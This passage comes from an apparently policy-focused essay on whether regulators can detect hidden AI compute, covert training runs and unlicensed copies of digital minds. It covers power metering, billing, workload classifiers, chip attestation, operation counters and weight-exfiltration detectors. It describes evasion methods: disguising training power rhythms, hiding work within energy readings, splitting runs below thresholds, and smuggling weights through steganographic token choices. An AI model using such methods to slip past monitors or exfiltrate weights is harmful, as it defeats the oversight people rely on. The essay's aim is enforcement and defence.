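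The companies that own AI hardware often rent it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rules for the big owners would reach these developers and thousands of lesser-known tenants.

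Some chips are outside this group. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of compute to unnamed "Other" customers, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Someone planning to hide copies would probably try to buy from that part of the market.

### Finding a data centre from above

Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The top site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego does on average. Sites that large are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used satellite images and permit records to cover 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A government with the power to demand records could presumably find more.

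China's data centres are harder to survey from outside. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres were in China, but it is hard to know how many large centres researchers have missed. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds, with a total capacity of over 24,000 megawatts.

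*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in commercial satellite pictures of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapour above a tower, and coloured ghosting in the pictures where fans were turning, suggested which buildings were in use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the campus was running about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B.

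That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The study found the site easily but measured its computing capacity only roughly, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Power use alone would also have been a poor guide to capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computers use 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that those of Colossus 2 use 946. Horinger therefore uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 7% as much compute. An inspector who saw only the electricity bill, and assumed that the chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, would overestimate Horinger's capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

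Counting in H100-equivalents can mislead, because software and memory also affect how much useful work a chip does. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while peak computing speed grew only 2.6 times. The same number of H100-equivalents could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If a law limited each company's agents by capping its H100-equivalents, it would allow more agent work every year without anyone amending it.

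### The hardware for one copy

Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) on 50,000 chips made in China. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this claim is technically plausible, but clusters of this size are now normal for large models.

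To run the finished model, a computer has to keep the parameters in fast memory. At 8 bits (one byte) each, a trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters fit on 13 chips. An operator would probably use 16, since the chips usually come in servers of eight and the model needs spare memory for its current work. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 10.2 kilowatts per server, so two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, about as much as 15 or 20 American homes.

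Smaller models need much less memory. Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming card. But the largest open-weight models no longer fit on such a card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 8 bits per parameter, it would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

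These requirements apply to the first instance. Once the parameters are in memory, the same chips can run many instances at once, and each additional one needs only some working memory and a share of the processing time.

### When a hidden operation becomes visible

The number of instances two servers can run depends on the model and on how fast each instance has to work. The table uses 50 instances for a trillion-parameter model, only as a round number for illustration.

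| Operation | Chips | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One small model (30 billion parameters) | 1 gaming card | about 0.6 kilowatts |
| 50 instances of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | 20 kilowatts |
| 1,000 instances | 320 | 410 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000 instances | 320,000 | 410 megawatts |

The gaming card could be in any bedroom. Even the owner Hanson describes, with 1,000 secret workers, would use no more electricity than many ordinary businesses and could fit the servers in a rented warehouse. Satellite images would show nothing unusual. An operation probably becomes hard to hide at around 10 megawatts, when it needs a large grid connection and the kind of cooling equipment Cottier and Bye counted. Sastry and colleagues caution that an operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

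With two servers running 50 instances, a million instances would need more than twice Horinger's power. If two servers could run 500, a million instances would still need about 41 megawatts, but the 1,000 secret workers would fit on four servers.

Under the same assumptions, hidden AI workers cost much more than Hanson's illustrative $10 a year for an emulation, at least for now. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, two servers use about $18,000 of electricity a year, or $360 per instance, and the operator also has to pay for the chips.

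### How quickly abilities leave the data centre

An operator with a few servers can run only models that are available outside the guarded data centres. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap in ability was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 measurement put the lag at about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

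The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, treats it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's tests found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch estimated six to seven months in October 2026. Because the tests and dates differ so much, it is hard to tell whether the lag is still shrinking.

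In 2025, Epoch AI found that a home computer with a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

A regulator who controls only the big data centres can therefore expect to keep a new ability inside them for months, or perhaps a year or two. The data centres will have better models by then, but that lead matters more for some rules than for others. For example, someone who wants cheap secret labour needs only a model that is good enough for the job.

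### Training without one big building

Training normally happens in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the sites combined changes only once every 38 minutes. Ansari reports that start-ups have used this approach to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across different continents. A trillion-parameter model is 100 times larger, and it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

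Splitting a training run among several compute providers could also keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up their deposits. BLOOM, an open model, took 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to a calculation Ansari cites, its developers could in theory have hidden the training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

Distributed training makes compute harder to detect, but it does little to reduce developers' dependence on a few suppliers. If Meituan had split its 50,000 chips evenly among sites in 50 towns, each site would have had 1,000 chips. With H100s, each would have drawn about 1.3 megawatts, which is much harder to spot than one 64-megawatt site. But Meituan would still have needed all 50,000 chips, and unless it smuggled them, a handful of manufacturers or cloud companies would have known about the order.

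### Is the window closing?

Ansari thinks regulators have limited time. Devices built into chips to count their operations or switch them off would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is about as long as Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for such devices to be practical. Ansari adds that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

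Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a model's abilities depend less and less on training alone. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, and they can compress it to run on consumer hardware. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation each time someone uses it. Current laws mostly count training operations, so they would miss such a model.

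Better chips also make a cluster easier to hide, because it needs less power for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If the difference comes from better chips, the power needed for a given amount of compute halves about every two years. At that rate, matching a cluster that draws 25 megawatts today would take about 6 megawatts in four years.

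But those records are also the best evidence for the opposite view, that the strongest systems will keep needing enormous sites. Epoch AI has projected that, if trends hold, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than twice the current capacity of Colossus 2. The leading developers may also use a growing share of the world's compute. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than everyone else have about 80% after five years.

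Ansari's point about reasoning also partly supports this view. If a model performs better because it uses more computation for each answer, then every capable instance needs more chip time, and a large population of them needs a larger building. This makes a limit on training easier to evade but a limit on the number of highly capable copies easier to enforce.

How long concentrated hardware will make enforcement easier therefore depends on the rule. Creating a million capable digital voters would take a power station's worth of electricity and hundreds of thousands of chips from very few suppliers. Huawei is unlikely to change that before 2030. But concentration has hardly ever made it easier to enforce a rule against keeping one mind captive. A large model needs only two servers and a small one a gaming card, and neither is visible in satellite images.

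Small models also weaken the case for limits on large populations of copies. If copies that fit on a gaming card are good enough to count as workers or voters, an operator could spread them over thousands of homes, or run them on other people's computers without permission, as Eckersley and Sandberg feared. Together the copies might use as much hardware as a data centre contains, but there would be no single building to inspect.

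## Can a regulator tell what a computer is running?

Suppose the owner of a data centre hides a thousand captive digital minds among a million legal digital workers. The captives don't change how the building looks, and they add only about 0.1% to the electricity bill. To catch the owner, an inspector has to learn something about the software.

Working from the outside in, inspectors could read the electricity meter, ask the compute provider for its bills and its customers' names, infer the type of work from how the chips behave, have the chips produce a signed statement about their software, count the chips' operations, or repeat some of the work and compare the results with a log. The outer methods mostly exist already but reveal little. The inner ones would reveal far more, but some of them don't exist yet.

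### How ready the methods are

Two surveys from 2026 rate these methods and many others. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. *Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, uses the same levels for 20 mechanisms that apply to inference, which means running finished models. The table gives the ratings for the methods discussed here. A token is a short piece of text, and companies bill for a model's work by the token.

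| Method | Rating in the hardware survey | Rating in the inference survey |
|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Deployable for finding large sites, near-term for recognising AI | Speculative (energy per request) |
| Billing records | Deployable | Deployable (tokens per request) |
| Customer checks | Near-term | Deployable (account identity only) |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative users, near-term with others | Near-term |
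| Attestation by chips | Near-term on commercial hardware, needs research to resist a determined owner | Near-term |
| Operation counters on chips | Needs research | Not covered |
| Rerunning logged work | Needs research | Not covered |

The hardware ratings are one author's reading of the published literature. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, but did not consult a panel of experts, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made secret progress. For the inference survey, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without partial credit for near misses, kappa falls to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few for a reliable estimate of agreement.

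A mechanism counts as "deployable" if a major provider already sells the underlying technology, even if that technology would not withstand cheating. Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms are deployable in this sense. Ansari then assessed each mechanism against adversaries with different roles and resources. Thirteen were adequate against an unsophisticated user, but none was adequate against a state that runs the service itself. Companies have become fairly good at monitoring their customers, but catching our data-centre owner would require an outsider to monitor the company, which is much harder.

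### The electricity meter

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a meter on the supply cable and an infrared camera outside give roughly the same information about how much equipment is working. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100 chips draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, assuming the servers run at about 80% of their rated power.

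The daily pattern of power use is at least as informative as the total. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while AI servers can run at nearly full power around the clock. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found that only 0.8% had an average load above 90% of their peak, few enough that an inspector could visit them all.

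Electricity companies already do something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity that entered each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips.

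An operator trying to hide AI chips would put them behind the electricity meter of a bigger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use enough electricity to hide 16 chips this way. Secretly training a large model with 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 130 such sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

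Those odds depend on the evader needing 130 sites. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden workers, sixteen chips can run about 50 instances of a large model, so someone who wants 50 captives needs only one site. An inspectorate making 30,000 inspections a year would have about a 13% chance of finding that site, if it is among the 235,000. By Becker's condition, the penalty would have to be nearly eight times the yearly gain. The same inspectorate could therefore be very good at catching secret training but rather poor at catching a small slaveholder.

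A faster meter can also give some indication of the type of work a computer is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference serves many unrelated requests and usually has no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator was not hiding anything, the program recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

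Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only very irregular scheduling worked well. It hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs after a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. However, the power readings were simulated, because real measurements from large sites are proprietary. Batteries between the chips and the meter might also smooth out the rhythm, and some ordinary work has a similar rhythm.

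Working out how much computation took place is harder still. Over a day, a machine's energy use is

E = r × C + E₀,

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is what the fans, idle chips and other equipment use. If r were fixed, anyone could calculate C from the meter. But r depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most that the energy reading leaves room for is

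[(r_high − r_low) × D + S] ÷ r_hidden,

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could plausibly take, r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take, and S is the uncertainty in E₀.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips and accounted for the time the declared work left free. In the worst case, the hidden work could amount to 116% of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule they constructed to match an honest energy reading still hid at least 41%. An electricity meter alone therefore puts hardly any limit on how much work a dishonest operator can hide.

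### Bills and customers

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider leaves better records than one that owns them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) surveys the information that compute providers already collect. Their bills record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify these records because the provider does the measuring. Providers also track power use and traffic between machines to keep their equipment working. By design, they usually cannot look at a customer's code or data.

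Billing records would be useful for enforcing a limit on the number of copies. If 16 chips can run 50 copies, a company licensed for 100 needs about 32 chips, or 768 chip-hours a day. If it is billed for 7,680 chip-hours a day, it may be running 1,000 copies. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a slower model or unrelated research, but the regulator would know which company to question.

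Bills are less useful if the customer has given a false name. Providers hold customers' names, addresses, card details and login locations, but *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a customer can fake much of this. It suggests stricter checks, like those banks make on risky clients, which can include investigating who ultimately owns a company. Such checks would be affordable to run on customers who rent enough hardware to train a leading model, because there are few of them, but many more customers want only two servers. In early 2024, the United States proposed identity checks for foreign customers of its compute providers.

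Someone trying to avoid attention could also rent from several providers at once. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches some fraction of a legal limit. Unless the providers share their totals, a customer can stay below the limit at each of them. Customers who buy their own chips do not appear in these records.

Companies that sell access to their own models have more detailed records. They count the tokens in every request and link them to an account, but they may not keep the content for long. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. An investigator who arrives after six weeks may be able to see exactly how many tokens an account was billed for, but not what the agent did.

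### Recognising the type of work

Workload classification uses measurements such as power draw, memory use and network traffic to work out what kind of job a computer is doing. Policy papers often quote an accuracy of 95%. Ansari traces this figure to classifiers that learned from a public dataset, the MIT Supercloud, and recognised AI training across ten model designs. The people whose jobs were recorded in that dataset were not trying to hide what they were running, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no one had systematically tested classification against people who were trying to hide it.

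Two groups have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses nine readings Nvidia's chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip, alternating between inventing disguises for training jobs and improving the detector. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the hardest of the disguises it had not been trained on.

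These results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when the suspect rents a machine in someone else's data centre, because the provider controls the machine. A suspect who owns the machine could report invented readings, or replay old ones while running something else.

An inspector can get around this by bringing the measuring instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried disguising training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Tested on disguises that were new to it, the program detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48% to 88%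 under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The experiment used only one chip, and the method requires physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of other jobs. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden training runs and the rest involve no training. The detector would flag nearly all ten, along with about 310 of the others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more violations, or treat alarms only as a reason to investigate.

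Classification of this kind could help to enforce a ban on creating new minds, if creating one requires training. It is less useful against illegal copying or captivity, because running another copy of an existing mind is inference, and the captives in our data centre do the same kind of work as their legal neighbours. Many large models consist of specialised parts, and a provider could log which parts each request activates, which might distinguish programming from looking up facts. Ansari found no company that offers this to customers or regulators. Such logs would still not separate a captive programmer from a free one, since both would activate the same parts.

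### Signed statements from the chip

An inspector could find out which model is running through attestation, which works roughly as follows. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, then calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns that number and the fingerprint, both signed with its key. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. If the signature is valid, the inspector can look up the fingerprint in a register of approved programs.

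For digital minds, the register would have to list the minds that are permitted. A blacklist of stolen minds would be nearly useless, because changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the law permits only registered minds, a stolen mind will be either unregistered, if the thief has altered the file, or registered to someone else. The register would also need to record how many instances each owner may run, since identical copies have the same fingerprint.

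Nvidia's H100 already has the basic machinery for attestation, which the company designed for customers who want to keep secrets from their compute provider. The same machinery can help check roughly where a chip is. But Ansari reports that it did not yet work across many chips, as a large model requires, and that its designers did not intend it to withstand an owner who can open the case. Intel's older version of the technology, SGX, was broken many times. According to Ansari, none of the four large AI services in the inference survey offers attested inference, although some of their parent companies sell suitable hardware.

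Ansari argues that it is enough if tampering with a chip costs more than complying, or leaves marks that inspectors can find later. Ordinary companies would mostly attack the software, which existing protections can handle if the manufacturer applies them properly. Well-equipped criminals could attack individual chips with commercially available tools. A state could dismantle a chip in a specialised laboratory, but would find it very expensive to do this thousands of times. The standard works better against a data centre with 100,000 chips than against a small slaveholder, who needs to defeat only 16.

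### Counting operations at the source

Chips could also keep a running total of their work. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but engineers added those counters for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's internal software can interfere with them. The researcher James Petrie has designed a much harder system to bypass, with up to 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reached zero, the block would stop the circuit it controls until a regulator sent a new licence. Together, the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no one who had manufactured this design or a rival one that puts a single guard processor in a sealed case.

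The lack of a trustworthy counter matters because the law already relies on counts of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Both rules rely on the developer's own count, and Ansari found no jurisdiction that had an independent technical way to check it.

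As Ansari points out, none of the existing regimes imposes duties based on the amount of inference. Extending the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to inference would not help detect hidden workers, because sixteen H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic would take about 50 years to reach it. A limit on copies would need a different measure, perhaps one that compares operations per day with the number of instances the owner has declared.

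American power stations show that metering at the source can work. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, large power stations had to install instruments in their chimneys that record sulphur dioxide and other emissions every hour. The owner runs the instruments and sends the data to the Environmental Protection Agency, but must calibrate them daily and have them tested regularly against a separate reference measurement. If an instrument fails, the owner has to fill the gap with estimates that become more unfavourable the longer data are missing, so a broken instrument is expensive. A plant that emits more than its permits allow pays a fixed fine for every excess ton and gives up permits from the following year.

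The agency has reported compliance at or near 100% in nearly every year since trading began in 1995. Sulphur dioxide emissions from the power sector have fallen by more than 90% since 1990, although cheap natural gas and other regulations explain part of the fall. The compliance figures depend on the plants' own instruments, but the agency can compare their readings with the amount and sulphur content of the fuel each plant burned.

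A regulator could copy most of this for chips. Inspectors could test a counter by running a computation of known size, and the regulator could treat a missing reading as full-speed use. Electricity meter readings would take the place of the fuel records, though they are much less precise. But chips, unlike power stations, can be moved to a warehouse, and the programme mainly covers generators above 25 megawatts. A data centre of that size is just as easy to keep track of, but the programme sets no precedent for monitoring millions of gaming computers.

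### Rerunning a sample of the work

An inspector can check what a computer ran by repeating part of the work. In Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, a model's developer saves snapshots of its weights at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks an interval, retrains the model from the first snapshot on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should also send a fingerprint of each snapshot to the inspector's server during training, so that the developer cannot change the record afterwards. The inspector and the developer would rerun the work on a neutral computer that both trust. Ansari rates these schemes as needing research, partly because nobody has yet proved them secure.

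The same idea could apply to a digital worker. The log would contain its saved state in the morning and everything it received during the day, and the inspector would rerun an hour of that day. The rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips that work in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and tiny rounding differences can build up. The inspector would have to allow some difference, but not enough to hide cheating.

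Nobody can afford to repeat everything, so the inspector would take a random sample. Let f be the fraction of the logged work that is illicit. A randomly chosen piece is clean with probability 1 − f, and k such pieces are all clean with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one illicit piece is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Illicit share of the logged work | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
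|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. Our thousand captives are about 0.1% of the workforce, so an inspector would need about 3,000 checks. If each check repeats one hour of one instance's work, the checks take 3,000 hours, a tiny fraction of the 24 million that the workers log every day. Inspectors may also fail to recognise an illicit piece. If they recognise only half, f is in effect halved, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding something when 1% of the pieces are illicit.

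All of this assumes the log is complete. An owner who keeps captives would presumably leave them out of the log, so f would be zero and no number of checks would find them. The inspector needs independent evidence that the log covers everything the chips did.

Rerunning the work helps a little with this too. An inspector who repeats the declared work under the same conditions can measure how much energy it takes, so the operator can no longer exaggerate that figure. Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the room for hidden work from 116% of the machine's capacity to 5.9% by combining this with the other restrictions they considered. In a data centre with capacity for a million workers, that still leaves room for about 59,000 captives. To find a thousand captives, the inspector would have to account for the chips' work to within about 0.1%, and of the methods discussed here, only counters on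 the chips could plausibly do that.

### Rice's theorem and encrypted computation

Some critics doubt that inspecting software can work even in principle, and cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

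Suppose an inspector had a procedure that could always tell whether a program would ever commit fraud. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then commits fraud if P finishes. Checking the new program for fraud would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the inspector's procedure cannot exist.

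The theorem applies only to a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program. A regulator can instead require programs to take a form it can check, and refuse the rest. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. Before such a program starts, a checker tries to establish that it will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't. If the checker can't establish this, Linux rejects the program, even though it might be harmless. Under a rule that permits only registered minds, a regulator can similarly compare a program's fingerprint with a list, which is easy, and refuse any program that isn't on it.

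Inspectors also often want to know what a program has already done. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, and they can find out by rerunning the program from its log. The theorem is more relevant to promises about future behavior. A registered mind has a known file, but nobody can tell from the file how it will respond to every situation, and in practice large neural networks are far too complicated for the kind of check that Linux performs.

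Encryption is a more practical obstacle. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. A compute provider could then run a captive mind without any way of knowing it. Computing this way is commonly thousands of times slower or more, though the slowdown varies widely with the task and the hardware, and specialised chips have not yet made the method practical for large models. At a slowdown of 1,000, the 50 instances that now fit on 16 chips would need 16,000 chips to work at the same pace. With cooling, those chips would draw about 26 megawatts, and an installation that size would be visible in a satellite image.

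A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the input. However, Ansari reports that for leading models the cost is still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

A faster way to keep a computation secret is to let the chip decrypt the data inside a protected area that the provider cannot read. A customer could hide a mind from the provider this way, usually with only a slight slowdown. But the protected area relies on the same hardware as attestation, so a law could allow customers to use it on condition that the chip gives the regulator a signed fingerprint of whatever is running there. That would work for rented machines, but someone who owns two servers in a warehouse has no provider to hide from and can refuse to let anybody in.

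## Can the copying of a digital mind be controlled?

People can copy a digital mind without permission in three ways. A thief can steal the file that holds its weights or saved state. A lawful owner of the file can run more copies than the law allows. A customer who never sees the file can collect the mind's answers and use them to train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. Better security for the file helps only against theft, because the owner already has access to the file and the customer doesn't need it.

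### Stealing the file

Developers usually grade their protection against theft on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identified 38 distinct lines of attack and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 most standard operations by the world's best hacking agencies. Level 5 could plausibly withstand even those agencies' top-priority operations.

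METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 developers whose safety policies cover weight security. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at about level 3, which would not keep out a determined state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the case shows how many people outside a company may have some form of access.

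*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents draft requirements for level 5, which assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and cut off from outside networks. Machines in the enclaves would run only code that staff have tested and signed. The group wants developers to have this option by 2028 or 2029, and it started with buildings and chips because those take longest.

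The chips matter because ordinary encryption protects a file only while it is stored or in transit. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a thief who controls the computer can take them at that point. Under the draft, only the AI chip would decrypt the weights, and it would encrypt everything it sends out. Engineers call this confidential computing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide part of this protection, but they depend on the server's main processor to keep intruders out of their memory, and the commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a thief could extract data by combining several individually approved operations.

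### Slowing the leak

Another defence is to limit how much data can leave. Take the trillion-parameter model from earlier, whose file fills 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, and a thief has taken over the servers that write them. If S is the size of the file, R the daily traffic and f the fraction of it that carries stolen data, the theft takes

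S ÷ (f × R)

days. A thief who could fill every answer with stolen data would finish in one day. If f is 0.5%, only 5 gigabytes get out each day and the theft takes 200 days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) shows how a developer might hold f that low. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, isolated computer that knows the seed can repeat the draw. If the first computer chose a different token, it may have been hiding data in its choices. Rounding differences affect any rerun, so the checker has to tolerate a few mismatches, and a careful thief can hide data among them. In the paper's tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic.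 Nobody has published such a test on a model with a trillion parameters.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) turned the comparison into an alarm that operators can check after every answer without accumulating false alarms. The alarm quickly caught thieves who ignored the seed, but some who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 answers. At 0.02 bits per token, leaking our file would take 400 trillion tokens, or 400 days of output from a service that writes a trillion tokens a day. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, and a 256-bit key would take just 12,800 tokens, which is a few long answers.

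A delay of 200 days would make stealing most commercial models pointless, since open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. It would protect an emulation less, because a stolen emulation would still be a person after 200 days, with the same secrets and the same capacity to suffer.

The draft standard for level 5 goes further and physically limits the connection out of each enclave, so that larger transfers must be made on encrypted disks. This suits a laboratory that uses its best model for internal research. It is less suitable for a digital mind that works for the public, because that mind has to communicate with people outside the enclave, and every message it sends could leak part of the model.

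### Running more copies than the law allows

None of this restrains the lawful owner. The main technical proposal for doing so is a run licence, which would use the on-chip counters described earlier to limit each owner to a fixed amount of work. Ansari compares the three designs. Petrie's small blocks would be hard to disable all at once, but each would be physically exposed. The sealed guard processor would be easier to protect, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip. Adapting chips' existing counters would be the cheapest option but also the weakest. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for owners who cooperate and developing the sealed processor for owners who don't.

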